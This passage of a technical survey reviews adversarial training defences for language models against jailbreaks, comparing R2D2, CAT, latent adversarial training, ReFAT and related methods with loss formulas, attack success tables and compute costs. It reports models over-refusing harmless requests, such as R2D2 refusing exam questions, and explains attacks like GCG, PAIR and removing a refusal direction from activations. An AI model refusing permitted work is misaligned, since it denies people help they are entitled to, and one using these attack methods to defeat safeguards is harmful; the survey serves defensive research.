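- an "away" loss, −log(1 − f(target | x)), which makes the harmful response less likely
- a "toward" loss, −log f(refusal | x), which makes one fixed refusal more likely
- an ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless conversations

The away loss flattens out once the target is improbable, falling from 2.3 at a probability of 0.9 to 0.01 at a probability of 0.01. The toward loss keeps raising the probability of the refusal until it is nearly certain. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes the third loss as necessary to stop the model from refusing everything.

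Training took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Running 4,000 searches from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours. Training was faster because it used a weaker attack. A given prompt came up about twice between resets, so it got only around 11 search steps in that time, while the model kept changing.

Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 takes about 166 million forward and backward passes in total, 299 times as many as one of their own methods, a successor from later in 2024 that perturbs embeddings. Their estimate assumes 2,000 updates with 32 attacked prompts each, settings they attribute to the public code. With the HarmBench paper's 500 updates and 8 prompts, and the rest of the formula unchanged, the total is about 10.5 million, or 19 times as many as their method. By the same formula, R2D2's search multiplies the passes in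 each update by about 44, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD, which attacks every image in the batch.

### Strong against suffixes, weak against rewriting

Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to Mistral 7B. They compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base without safety training, and with Llama 2 7B Chat, which had gone through several rounds of manual red teaming (people attacking the model to find failures). The table gives ASRs on HarmBench's test requests. The benchmark's own judge, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, scored the responses, with a separate text-matching check for copyright requests. PAIR and TAP use another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the target complies. AutoDAN evolves prompts from handwritten jailbreaks.

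| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in R2D2's training) | 69.4% | 6.3% | 31.9% |
| AutoDAN | 75.6% | 17.2% | 0.0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.5% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| PAIR | 59.1% | 47.8% | 9.4% |
| TAP | 67.8% | 61.9% | 9.1% |
| No attack, plain request | 67.8% | 15.0% | 0.6% |

In February 2024 this was the best published result against GCG for a defence built into the model. Against PAIR and TAP, R2D2 was only slightly better than a model with no safety training and several times worse than Llama 2. The comparison with Zephyr also makes R2D2 look better than it should, because Zephyr complied with two-thirds of plain harmful requests, so any training on refusals would probably have helped.

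This pattern would suggest gradient masking in an image classifier, but it is weaker evidence here. Attacks on images search the same small set of perturbations whether or not they use gradients, while PAIR and TAP can rewrite the whole request, which GCG cannot do. R2D2 may have made the model robust to suffixes but left it vulnerable to rewritten requests, without masking any gradients.

### The cost to harmless requests

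On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the R2D2 model scored 6.0, against 6.5 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the method preserved general performance. Xhonneux and colleagues found that standard tests had missed R2D2's tendency to refuse exam questions. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, is usually run without the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. Without the template, R2D2 scored 61.7% and Zephyr scored 60.3%. With it, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions and Zephyr refused none. A version of Zephyr trained with Xhonneux and colleagues' own method refused 217, so the problem remained even when the attacks used in training needed less computation.

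Xhonneux and colleagues also wrote 40 harmless requests in the same grammatical style as HarmBench's harmful ones, such as "Tell me a story". The R2D2 model answered 17 of them (42.5%). It did answer when the same request began with "Could you please". Polite wording should make no difference, but it sometimes got harmful requests through as well. When they rephrased HarmBench requests politely, the ASR for R2D2 was 12.5%, although GCG had an ASR of zero in their tests of the same model.

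### Does the model learn harm, or the look of an attack?

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) turns this kind of observation into a general objection. Training that evaluates only a model's outputs may teach superficial alignment, because the model can lower its loss on adversarial examples by learning spurious features of them. Suppose every harmful prompt in the training set ends in a garbled suffix and no harmless prompt does. A model that refuses harmful requests would then produce the same outputs on the training set, and have the same loss, as a model that refuses any prompt with a garbled suffix. But the second model would help with harmful requests written in plain prose and refuse a recipe request that happened to end in garbled text.

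R2D2's results fit this account. With no attack, it complied with 1% of HarmBench's short, self-contained harmful requests but with 48% of those that came with a passage of context. Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 0% and 3%. Most models comply more often when a request includes context, on average 46% of the time against 24%, so the cue does not fully explain the difference, but R2D2's gap is unusually wide. These results don't prove which features the model uses. That would require changing one feature at a time, and the polite rewording comes closest to doing so.

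The obvious response is to broaden the training set with harmful requests that lack suffixes and harmless requests that have them, which would remove the ambiguity in the example above. Because R2D2 was weak against PAIR and TAP, Mazeika and colleagues similarly suggested that training may need several kinds of attack. Ziegler's post had proposed updating the model more often. Once the classifier catches every example that looks like an attack, adversaries have to write examples that look like ordinary text, and the telltale signs stop being useful. Neither project is a fair test of combining the two proposals, because R2D2 updated its attacks constantly but used only one kind, and the Redwood project used several kinds but rarely updated.

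Training on a variety of attacks has not been enough on its own so far. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested three defences, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train on a mixture of rule-based and optimised attacks in the hope that the resistance will carry over to new ones. Stronger adaptive attacks got past them. Even after a developer removes the shortcuts that the chosen attacks reveal, an attacker can look for prompts outside that set.

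*Foundational Challenges* suggests other approaches, including process supervision, which rewards the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answer, and consistency training, which teaches a model to respond the same way when the wording around a request changes. In 2024 it called research on the latter highly preliminary. By May 2026, consistency training had produced substantial results, at least against fixed attacks. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), a version that works on the model's internal activations cut the success rate of fixed attack templates on Qwen3-8B from 62.6% to 0.0%.

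A model can also take a shortcut in its output by always opening with a refusal. Because language models write one token at a time, such a model looks safe in an ordinary test. Akhondzadeh and colleagues warn that adversarial training can then overlook whether the model would recover if an attack got it to start complying. Earlier work trained models to recover from a fixed set of harmful openings. Their October 2026 method uses openings that the current model produces under attack, so it again requires fresh searches.

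### Stored prompts and fresh searches

Developers have to decide how often to change the attack prompts. According to Mazeika and colleagues, *Baseline Defenses* trained on a fixed set of harmful prompts in 2023, with no search against the changing model, and got negative results. Ge and colleagues published a method the same year that generated new prompts four times during training, while R2D2 changed some of its prompts at every update. The three studies also used different models and attacks, so they do not isolate the effect of changing the prompts more often.

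The main advantage of stored prompts is that anyone can rerun them. If two models, or two runs of the same training recipe with different seeds, get different ASRs on identical prompts, the models must differ, provided the scoring is the same. Keeping the scoring the same takes care, because Mazeika and colleagues found that the response length allowed during testing could change an ASR by up to 30%, and that earlier papers had not standardised it. HarmBench fixes this length at 512 tokens.

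Stored attack prompts become less effective as models change, and if they enter the training data, a low attack success rate on them may only show that the model has learned to recognise them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that language-model research could repeat the cycle of flawed defences and corrected evaluations seen in research on image models.

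Fresh searches find current weaknesses but take a lot of computation. HarmBench has 400 text requests, so at 20 minutes each, one GCG attack on every request takes about 133 GPU-hours. That is slightly more than R2D2's entire training run took, and running the attacks with five seeds would take 667 GPU-hours. Xhonneux and colleagues limited their robustness tests to 40 requests, citing the computation that attacks like GCG require. With so few requests, an ASR of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Their paper gives PAIR's ASR against R2D2 as 40% in the text and 60% in a table, while HarmBench's larger test gave 47.8%.

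The judge is another source of error. A search that keeps every prompt the judge marks as successful also keeps those it marks wrongly, and trying more candidates produces more of these errors. HarmBench therefore provides one judge for the search and another for the final score. They agreed with human labels 88.6% and 93.2% of the time, respectively. The first made 51 errors and the second made 41, with only 26 on the same examples.

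*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* reports results on fixed templates separately from results against trained attackers. It trains a new attacker from scratch against each combination of model and defence, using 15 harmful behaviours, and then tests that attacker on 85 others. It also gives confidence intervals. The 0.0% result on Qwen3-8B, which covers only the fixed templates, has an upper bound of 3.8%.

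## From 2024: perturbing activations instead of prompts

### Perturbing the embeddings

In 2024, two research teams searched for attacks inside the model instead of in the prompt. They perturbed the embeddings or the activations, which are the vectors that each later layer produces. These values are continuous, so PGD works on them without token swaps. Most attackers can only write prompts, so both teams had to find out whether a model that resists these latent perturbations also resists written attacks.

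Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed the embeddings. Their attack adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. The length of δᵢ may not exceed ε, which they set at 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. The search takes ten steps of the form

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log f(ŷ | x + δ))

where x is the embedded request, ŷ is a prescribed harmful response, and f(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability that the model gives to that response. The attack loss is therefore −log f(ŷ | x + δ), and the search tries to lower it.

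The defence loss of their first algorithm, CAT, has the same three parts as R2D2's. With y as a fixed refusal, and x_u and y_u as a harmless request and its answer, it is

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ) − log f(y_u | x_u)

In order, the terms are the toward loss, the away loss and the loss on harmless conversations, which protects utility. This away loss keeps falling by 2.3 for every tenfold drop in the harmful response's probability, whereas R2D2's flattens out. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added cut-offs to stop training from pushing either of the first two terms too far. They also tried R2D2's away loss, but found no settings that made a model robust and left it with any utility.

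Their second algorithm, CAPO, needs no harmless data. It compares the model under attack with a frozen copy of the original model that receives the plain request. If h is the increase in the log-odds of the refusal over the harmful response, relative to the copy, the loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds of refusing are about 7.4 times as high as the copy's. Pushing the model further towards refusal raises the loss. A smaller β sets a higher target for h, which made models more robust but less useful. When they also perturbed the frozen copy, in a closely related version of the loss, training became unstable. They suspect that the copy's probabilities for the plain request are roughly the right reference values for a refusal.

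The resistance carried over to text attacks, though unevenly. On 40 HarmBench requests, PAIR had an ASR of 10% against a Zephyr model trained with CAT, well below either of the paper's two figures for R2D2. Phi-3-mini, a small model, resisted every GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attack after CAPO, but PAIR still often succeeded against it after CAT. Running CAPO without perturbations did not make a Gemma model more robust, so searching for perturbations was necessary. A single attack step of size ε worked about as well as ten, with slightly lower utility. This single step is much like FGSM, which caused catastrophic overfitting in image classifiers, but Xhonneux and colleagues report no such collapse.

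They also found that Gemma models that were more resistant to embedding attacks were more resistant to GCG, with a correlation of 0.99. The p-value, 0.0075, is what such a correlation would give with only four models, so this is weaker support than it looks for using embedding attacks as a faster substitute.

### Targeted latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed activations deeper in the model. They reasoned that deeper layers represent more abstract features, so training there might remove the mechanisms that produce a harmful behaviour instead of only suppressing it. They say their results support this idea but do not confirm it.

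In latent adversarial training (LAT), f turns a prompt into activations and g turns the activations into a response. The inner problem is to find a perturbation δ that lowers the loss on a harmful response ỹ, and the outer problem is to lower the loss on a safe response y under the same δ:

inner: min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

outer: min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

The perturbation is added to the residual stream, the running set of vectors that each layer reads and adds to, at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Each layer has its own limit on the perturbation's length. The perturbation applies only at the prompt's token positions, because the search for it and the update to the model use different responses. In the jailbreak experiments, the defence loss raises the probability of a refusal and lowers that of the harmful response, and the attack uses the same loss with the two responses swapped.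 To protect utility, the team alternated these updates with ordinary fine-tuning on harmless conversations for Llama 2. For Llama 3, they used a KL penalty on changes from the original model's predictions, which generally worked better.

An earlier version of LAT, by Stephen Casper and colleagues, was untargeted, meaning its search only moved the model away from good behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others. In *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) later found a related difference in one-step perturbation attacks on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At the most vulnerable layer, attacks succeeded 74% of the time with perturbations computed from a harmful response and 28% of the time with perturbations computed from a refusal.

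Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with embedding attacks and compared this with refusal training without attacks. The table shows ASRs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Those for the two trained versions are averages over three seeds. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's reply for it. AutoPrompt is a token search similar to GCG, and many-shot attacks fill the prompt with examples of harmful compliance.

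| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement on every attack except PAIR, where it made the model more vulnerable. Adding the perturbations cut the remaining ASRs by half or more, while accuracy on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The true ASRs may be lower than those in the table, because the team estimated that sometimes most of the successes its automated judge recorded were false.

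The method also helped with backdoors, where a hidden phrase in the prompt makes a model behave harmfully. A text search would have to find the phrase, but a latent perturbation can produce the harmful behaviour without it. On one of five backdoored models, ordinary preference training raised a safety score, measured with the phrase in the prompt, from −12.9 to −8.7, and adding LAT raised it to 2.7.

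### How much computation it saves

Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 forward and backward passes to improve one attack prompt in R2D2, compared with 20 for their embedding attack. Sheshadri and colleagues counted passes over whole training runs on Llama 2, and found that R2D2 took 6,558 times as many as plain refusal training, while their own method took 9 times as many. Their method therefore used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours.

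GPU-hours are a better guide than the number of passes to what a developer would pay, because some passes are faster than others. GCG can test many candidates in one batch, which a GPU handles efficiently. The new method was still a clear improvement in 2024, since it matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and capability on Llama 2.

The ninefold increase over refusal training remains, and the method still needs careful tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the dataset, the choice of layers and the size of the perturbation all strongly affected the results. They also reported that stable training depended on mixing in ordinary fine-tuning and on handling invalid numerical values (NaNs). Training became unstable when they added LAT to R2D2, and they left that combination for later work.

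### Latent Personality Alignment: 66 harmless statements

*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, July 2026) keeps the search but replaces the harmful training data with 66 short statements from a public collection of personality-test items. Each statement expresses an undesirable version of conscientiousness, agreeableness or emotional stability, such as "I insult people". The method, Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), searches for a latent perturbation that makes the model agree with the statement, and trains the model to answer "I do not agree with this statement" under that perturbation. LPA uses no harmful requests in training, and it uses neither ordinary fine-tuning nor a KL penalty to protect utility.

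The attack perturbs the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together. Each outer step runs 16 PGD iterations and then 4 model updates on one batch. Thirty outer steps contain 480 attack iterations and 120 updates. A run takes only minutes on one GPU, mainly because the dataset is so small. The targeted LAT baseline used 75 times as many harmful examples (4,947 prompts), plus 165,297 harmless ones.

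Merzouk and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B eight times. The average ASR on HarmBench was at or near zero for plain requests and for GCG, PAIR, AutoPrompt, AutoDAN and TAP. They stopped at step 30 because the model began to lose utility after that. Its scores on exam questions, arithmetic and factual accuracy were still almost unchanged at that step. LAT needed 100 steps to reduce the ASR on plain requests to about 5%, and each of its steps uses much more data. They also stopped LAT when utility began to fall, which left the model more vulnerable than in the original LAT paper.

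LPA could in principle work simply by making the model refuse more often. Merzouk and colleagues tested this on OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts that widely used models often refuse. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them, the LPA model 66% and the LAT model 99%. LPA's increase of 13 percentage points is a real drawback, but it is much smaller than LAT's at a similar level of safety.

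Other tests make it harder to say what the personality statements contribute. The team trained versions with the answers reversed, with the answers shuffled, and with statements about unrelated traits such as artistic interests. These versions also eventually reached low ASRs, but with severe losses of utility. At an ASR of 5%, the main version kept at least 19% more of its score on a short exam benchmark than any alternative. So the right statements and answers seem to limit the damage to the model, but a low ASR alone is weak evidence that it has learned better traits. The training instructions also told the model that it could refuse to answer, but the ASR on plain requests was still low, at 4%, when the team removed that sentence.

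Results on other models were weaker. On Llama-3-8B, LPA was about level with LAT against jailbreaks and no better on plain requests. On Mistral-7B, which has had less safety training, LPA cut GCG's ASR from 78% to 3%, but the ASR of plain requests only fell from 79% to 33%. An attacker would therefore do better to ask directly than to use GCG. R2D2 was similarly sensitive to what an attack looked like. Merzouk and colleagues say they did not tune the number of steps for Mistral, yet they report its results after 8 steps instead of 30.

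They also varied which layers were perturbed and how large the perturbation could be, two settings that Sheshadri and colleagues had found influential. When they perturbed one layer at a time, layers 8 to 16 gave the largest reductions in ASR, while the embeddings and the final layers gave much smaller ones. Perturbing several layers together reached a given ASR in fewer steps than any single layer. Raising the limit on the perturbation's length always lowered the ASR, but only slightly beyond a length of 1. The main runs used a limit of 6. This suggests that LPA's safety gains do not depend on a finely tuned limit, although the comparison covers only ASR, not utility.

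GCG and AutoPrompt searched directly against the trained models, so those tests were adaptive. The team did not design an attack around the personality questionnaire or test any model with more than eight billion parameters.

### Activations that no prompt may produce

A latent search can find a perturbation that no attacker could cause by typing. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can receive only 32,000 different embeddings at each position in a prompt, but a perturbed embedding can fall anywhere between them. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and two unrelated ones are at right angles, which puts them about 1.41 apart. A perturbation of length 0.1 covers about a fourteenth of that distance, so it will almost never turn one token into another. Deeper in the model, it is harder to tell whether an attacker could produce the perturbed activations, because each activation depends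 on many tokens and a very different prompt might produce the same values.

The University of Oxford's *Enhancing safety alignment in LLMs via realistic latent adversarial training*, a proposal for a master's project, argues that training on unreachable activations, which no valid prompt can produce, wastes the model's capacity. The model may become less useful as it learns to resist attacks that cannot happen. Developers limit the problem by keeping the search close to known harmful prompts, but this also excludes activations that a new kind of attack might produce. The project would instead penalise or forbid unreachable activations and then search more widely. The proposal has no experiments, and it would need a test for reachability that takes little compute and avoids the text search that latent methods were designed to replace.

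Unreachable perturbations can still be useful for training. Xhonneux and colleagues' perturbed embeddings almost certainly matched no real tokens, but the models became more resistant to GCG. It is unclear how much utility the models could have kept if the search had covered only reachable activations.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) compares simulated attacks with real ones. Its method searches for perturbations that imitate a jailbroken model, without using real jailbreaks, and trains a small steering mechanism to move the resulting activations back towards refusal while the model runs. On three models and six families of jailbreak, attack success rates were mostly below 5%. As training went on, the simulated activations covered more of the directions found in real jailbreaks, which may explain the growing robustness. However, a search can cover every direction found in real attacks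 and still spend much of its time on activations no prompt produces.

### One target, similar failures

Targeted LAT searches for perturbations that elicit one prescribed harmful response to each request, usually a direct answer. Real jailbreaks can draw out harmful material in many forms, such as role-play, computer code or another language. In *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (October 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that a fixed target therefore produces similar failures, and that the model learns to resist only those. Their method uses no target response and searches for many different perturbations at once.

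The method adds each of 64 directions, v₁ to v₆₄, in turn to the activations at layer 10 and measures the resulting shift at layer 20, where the model's behaviour should be easier to see. It averages each direction's shift over eight harmful prompts, makes the 64 averages the columns of a matrix C, and adjusts the directions to maximise C's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. The singular values measure how far the shifts extend along perpendicular axes.

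The nuclear norm of two shifts of length 1 is 2 if they are at right angles but only 1.41 if they are identical, so maximising it favours shifts that are large and different. The averaging favours directions with a consistent effect, because a direction that shifts half the prompts one way and half the opposite way has an average shift of zero. The outer problem trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all of these perturbations. On harmless requests, a KL penalty keeps the perturbed model's answers close to the original model's.

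In a ten-step trace of one search, the directions were at first random and very different from each other, and only 17% of the outputs were harmful. The first step raised that share to 30% but made the shifts much more alike, cutting their effective number of independent directions from 55 to 22. The share reached 72% by the second step and then stayed between 62% and 72%, while the effective number recovered to around 40 or more. The harmful outputs also became more varied in meaning. The early loss of variety resembles the narrowing that Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid, but this search recovered from it.

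They compared the method with targeted LAT and three other defences, including the one by Hu and colleagues. The table shows average scores from StrongREJECT, an automated judge that rates how harmful and useful a response is. These scores are not ASRs, but lower is still better. CodeChameleon is a jailbreak that disguises a request as a coding task.

| Model and attack | No defence | Targeted LAT | Target-free |
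|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TAP | 34.3 | 17.7 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CodeChameleon | 23.3 | 19.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 29.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, CodeChameleon | 22.3 | 19.2 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B, CodeChameleon | 25.9 | 22.8 | 8.9 |

The CodeChameleon results are the best evidence for the argument about narrow targets. None of the four older defences lowered the attack's score much on any of the three models, while the new method cut it by well over half. However, targeted LAT did slightly better than the new method against a few-shot attack on Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues do not report how much these results varied across seeds.

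On Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal on OR-Bench rose from 5.6% without a defence to 12.5% with the new method and 21.5% with targeted LAT. The training data included 1,000 borderline prompts from the same benchmark, separate from the test prompts, which probably helped limit over-refusal. LAT's 21.5% is far below the 99% that Merzouk and colleagues measured, but they used especially difficult test prompts, a different Qwen model and different training. The two figures therefore do not conflict, and they show how much the measured over-refusal under LAT depends on the set-up.

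Chen and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of variety on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained with no perturbation, with one targeted perturbation, with all 512 directions from a larger search, and with the 64 most dissimilar of those 512. The 64 directions worked as well as all 512 and better than the single targeted perturbation. Training without perturbations gave the lowest training loss but left the model most vulnerable. They conclude that variety matters more than the number of directions. Their results show that 512 directions are unnecessary, but going from one direction to 64 changes both number and variety. A comparison with 64 similar directions would have separated the two.

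Finding 64 perturbations takes a reported 0.77 seconds (0.012 seconds each), about as long as the 0.85 seconds targeted LAT takes to find one. But the search needs about 64 times as much activation memory. It is also sensitive to perturbation strength. A strength of 15 worked best on Qwen2.5-7B, and stronger perturbations made the model slightly less robust and increased over-refusal. For Llama and Mistral, Chen and colleagues used 1.5.

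### Vulnerable layers that move

Developers usually choose which layers to perturb before training starts. Gu and colleagues tested whether the weakest layer stays the same once training begins. They added random noise, scaled to match the model's normal activations, to one layer at a time and recorded how often it made the model comply with 100 harmful requests. They then trained each model to give its original safe response when this kind of noise was added at layers where earlier attacks had succeeded. This training involves no search, and on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it took about 10% longer than ordinary fine-tuning. Finally, they blended the new weights with the old ones to preserve general ability.

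| Model | Weakest layer before | Weakest layer after | ASR there before | ASR there after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17 | 16 | 33% | 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9 | 7 | 60% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27 | 14 | 44% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14 | 19 | 36% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 15 | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 | 14 | 35% | 30% |

In all six models, a different layer became the weakest, and Gu and colleagues warn that repairing one layer may expose another. If so, perturbations at a fixed layer become less informative as training proceeds, even if the search at that layer works perfectly.

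Some of these shifts may just be measurement noise. The ASR at the weakest layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 42%, 56% or 65% depending on the seed, and several models had more than one layer with a similar ASR, so a small change could alter which layer ranked weakest. Gu and colleagues give the weakest layer of the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as 14 in one place and 19 in another, and they also say the weakness moved to layer 19 after training. The shifts of 13 layers in Qwen2.5-7B and 8 in Llama-3.1-8B are harder to explain as noise.

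The training also lowered vulnerability across the whole network, including at layers it had not perturbed. Gu and colleagues recommend defences that cover the whole model, but they did not test one. LAT and LPA partly do this by perturbing several layers at once. A developer could also remeasure which layers are weakest during training and move the perturbations to them, though this would take more computation.

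### Refusal in fewer directions

LAT can also change how a model represents refusal. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original, one trained with embedding perturbations, and one trained with the earlier, untargeted form of LAT at layer 4. For each version, they subtracted the activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones and measured how many directions they needed to describe the differences. Two directions explained about 74% of the variance after LAT, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training. The researchers had expected the perturbations to spread refusal over more directions.

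This concentration matters to an attacker who can edit a model's activations, because removing the main refusal direction can stop a model from refusing. When Abbas and colleagues removed the direction computed from each model's own activations, the LAT model still refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original model and 38.1% for the embedding-trained model. The confidence intervals for the first two overlap, so LAT may not have made this attack easier, but embedding training clearly made it harder.

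The LAT model resisted the attack better when the direction came from one of the other models. The direction from the LAT model was the most damaging to all three. Abbas and colleagues take this as a sign that LAT gives the model a more complete representation of refusal, which is more resistant to attacks derived from other models but easier for someone with access to the weights to find and remove. They tested only one model and did not examine targeted LAT, whose perturbations aim at a specific harmful response and might affect refusal differently.

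## From 2024: replacing the search with fixed perturbations and targets

Latent attacks made the inner search much faster, but developers still had to tune it. Other methods from 2024 onwards use no gradient search. They calculate a perturbation from averages, set a target that stays the same throughout the run, write the harmful state into the training example, or select difficult prompts before training starts. Most of them make adversarial training close to ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. Without the search, however, training can no longer reveal failures its designers did not anticipate.

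### Subtracting the refusal direction

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) replaces the search with a subtraction. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, built it on a 2024 finding by Andy Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To estimate the direction at a given layer, they run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, record the activation h at the last token of each prompt, and subtract one average from the other:

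r = (average h over harmful prompts) − (average h over harmless prompts)

Dividing r by its length gives a unit vector, r̂. Refusal feature ablation (RFA) then changes the activation of a harmful prompt to

h′ = h − r̂(r̂ᵀh) + r̄

where r̂ᵀh measures how far h extends along the direction, and r̄ is the average of the component r̂(r̂ᵀh) over harmless prompts.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and that harmful prompts average (4, 4.5) and harmless ones average (1, 0.5). Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful prompt with activation (5, 2.5) extends 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5 units along r̂. Subtracting 5r̂ leaves (2, −1.5). The average harmless prompt extends 1 unit along r̂, so adding r̄ = (0.6, 0.8) gives (2.6, −0.7). The new activation extends as far along the refusal direction as the average harmless prompt does, and its component at right angles to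 that direction is unchanged.

ReFAT trains the model to refuse harmful requests after such a subtraction. It applies the subtraction to a random half or so of the harmful requests and leaves the rest, and all harmless conversations, unchanged. It omits the r̄ term, which slowed training and made little difference. In the example, removing the component from both groups would put both averages at (0.4, −0.3). The averages differ only along this direction, so without it the model has to recognise harm from subtler features.

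The trained models still refused most requests when the RFA attack in the tests added r̄ back, which is evidence that they did not learn to treat the component's absence as the sign of harm. A model could in principle learn this, because only harmful requests lose the component.

The activations change as the weights do, so Yu and colleagues recompute the direction every 4 updates from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. This adds an average of 16 prompts per update, half of a 32-example batch, so each ReFAT update needs 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass. (On Gemma, with batches of 8, the same 16 prompts would add two forward passes.) They count 11 forward and 11 backward passes each for CAT and LAT, and 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes for R2D2. By these counts, ReFAT needs about 1,000 times fewer passes in total than R2D2. Yu and colleagues give the figure as 1,700, which is the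 ratio for forward passes alone.

The table shows ASRs on 400 requests, averaged over three automated judges. Refusal training used the same data without the subtraction.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B, refusal training | Llama-3-8B, ReFAT | Mistral-7B, refusal training | Mistral-7B, ReFAT | Gemma-7B, refusal training | Gemma-7B, ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 4.9% | 7.6% | 13.5% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 5.2% |
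| GCG | 28.3% | 13.3% | 57.5% | 16.6% | 54.7% | 11.6% |
| PAIR | 29.1% | 11.5% | 43.4% | 21.8% | 29.5% | 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 1.5% | 0.9% | 50.1% | 28.5% | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 7.2% | 5.5% | 15.3% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| RFA | 50.8% | 10.4% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

On Llama, CAT and LAT did better than ReFAT against GCG (11.8% and 9.1%) but worse against PAIR (16.1% and 20.7%), so ReFAT roughly matched them overall while using about a ninth as many passes. The ReFAT model answered 97.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 97.2% for the original model, although its training data included 150 other prompts from that benchmark.

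Yu and colleagues left R2D2 out of the Gemma comparison because they had memory and instability problems. On the other models, slight changes to the default settings of R2D2 or CAT often made the results much worse. ReFAT was also sensitive to its settings. Training was most stable when they removed the refusal direction only from the last half or three-quarters of the layers, and more than one pass through the data tended to raise the ASR. They do not report how much the results vary across seeds.

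### Does the subtraction approximate the worst case?

Yu and colleagues claim that RFA approximates the worst perturbation a search could find. To test this, they compared the refusal direction with 99 random directions of the same length and ranked them by their effect on the model's preference for refusing. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the top.

That is an easy test to pass. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers at each position. If small perturbations have roughly linear effects, a random direction typically has about 1.6% of the effect of the worst direction, and the strongest of 99 random directions has about 4%. A direction with only 10% of the worst effect would therefore rank first among them almost every time. A fair test would compare RFA with a perturbation found by an optimised search.

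Other experiments give better support, at least for the original models. GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks all shifted activations away from the refusal direction much more than expected by chance. When Yu and colleagues restored the component these attacks had removed, most of the attacks stopped working.

RFA seems to be a strong perturbation at the start of training but less representative of the worst case by the end. On all three original models, it succeeded more often than any of the four text attacks. On the ReFAT version of Mistral, however, AutoDAN succeeded 28.5% of the time and RFA 21.1%, and on the ReFAT version of Llama, GCG and PAIR both did slightly better than RFA. Recomputing the direction accounts for changes in the activations, but it does not show whether attacks have begun to work in some other way.

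### Circuit breakers

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) changed the activations that accompany a harmful response instead of the prompts that lead to it. They reasoned that a model needs much the same internal states to write harmful material whichever attack elicits it, so a developer only has to cover the harmful outputs.

Their method keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Let h₀(x) be the copy's activations on a text x, and h(x) those of the model in training. For harmful texts x_s and texts to preserve x_r, the loss is

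c_s · max(0, cos(h₀(x_s), h(x_s))) + c_r · ‖h₀(x_r) − h(x_r)‖

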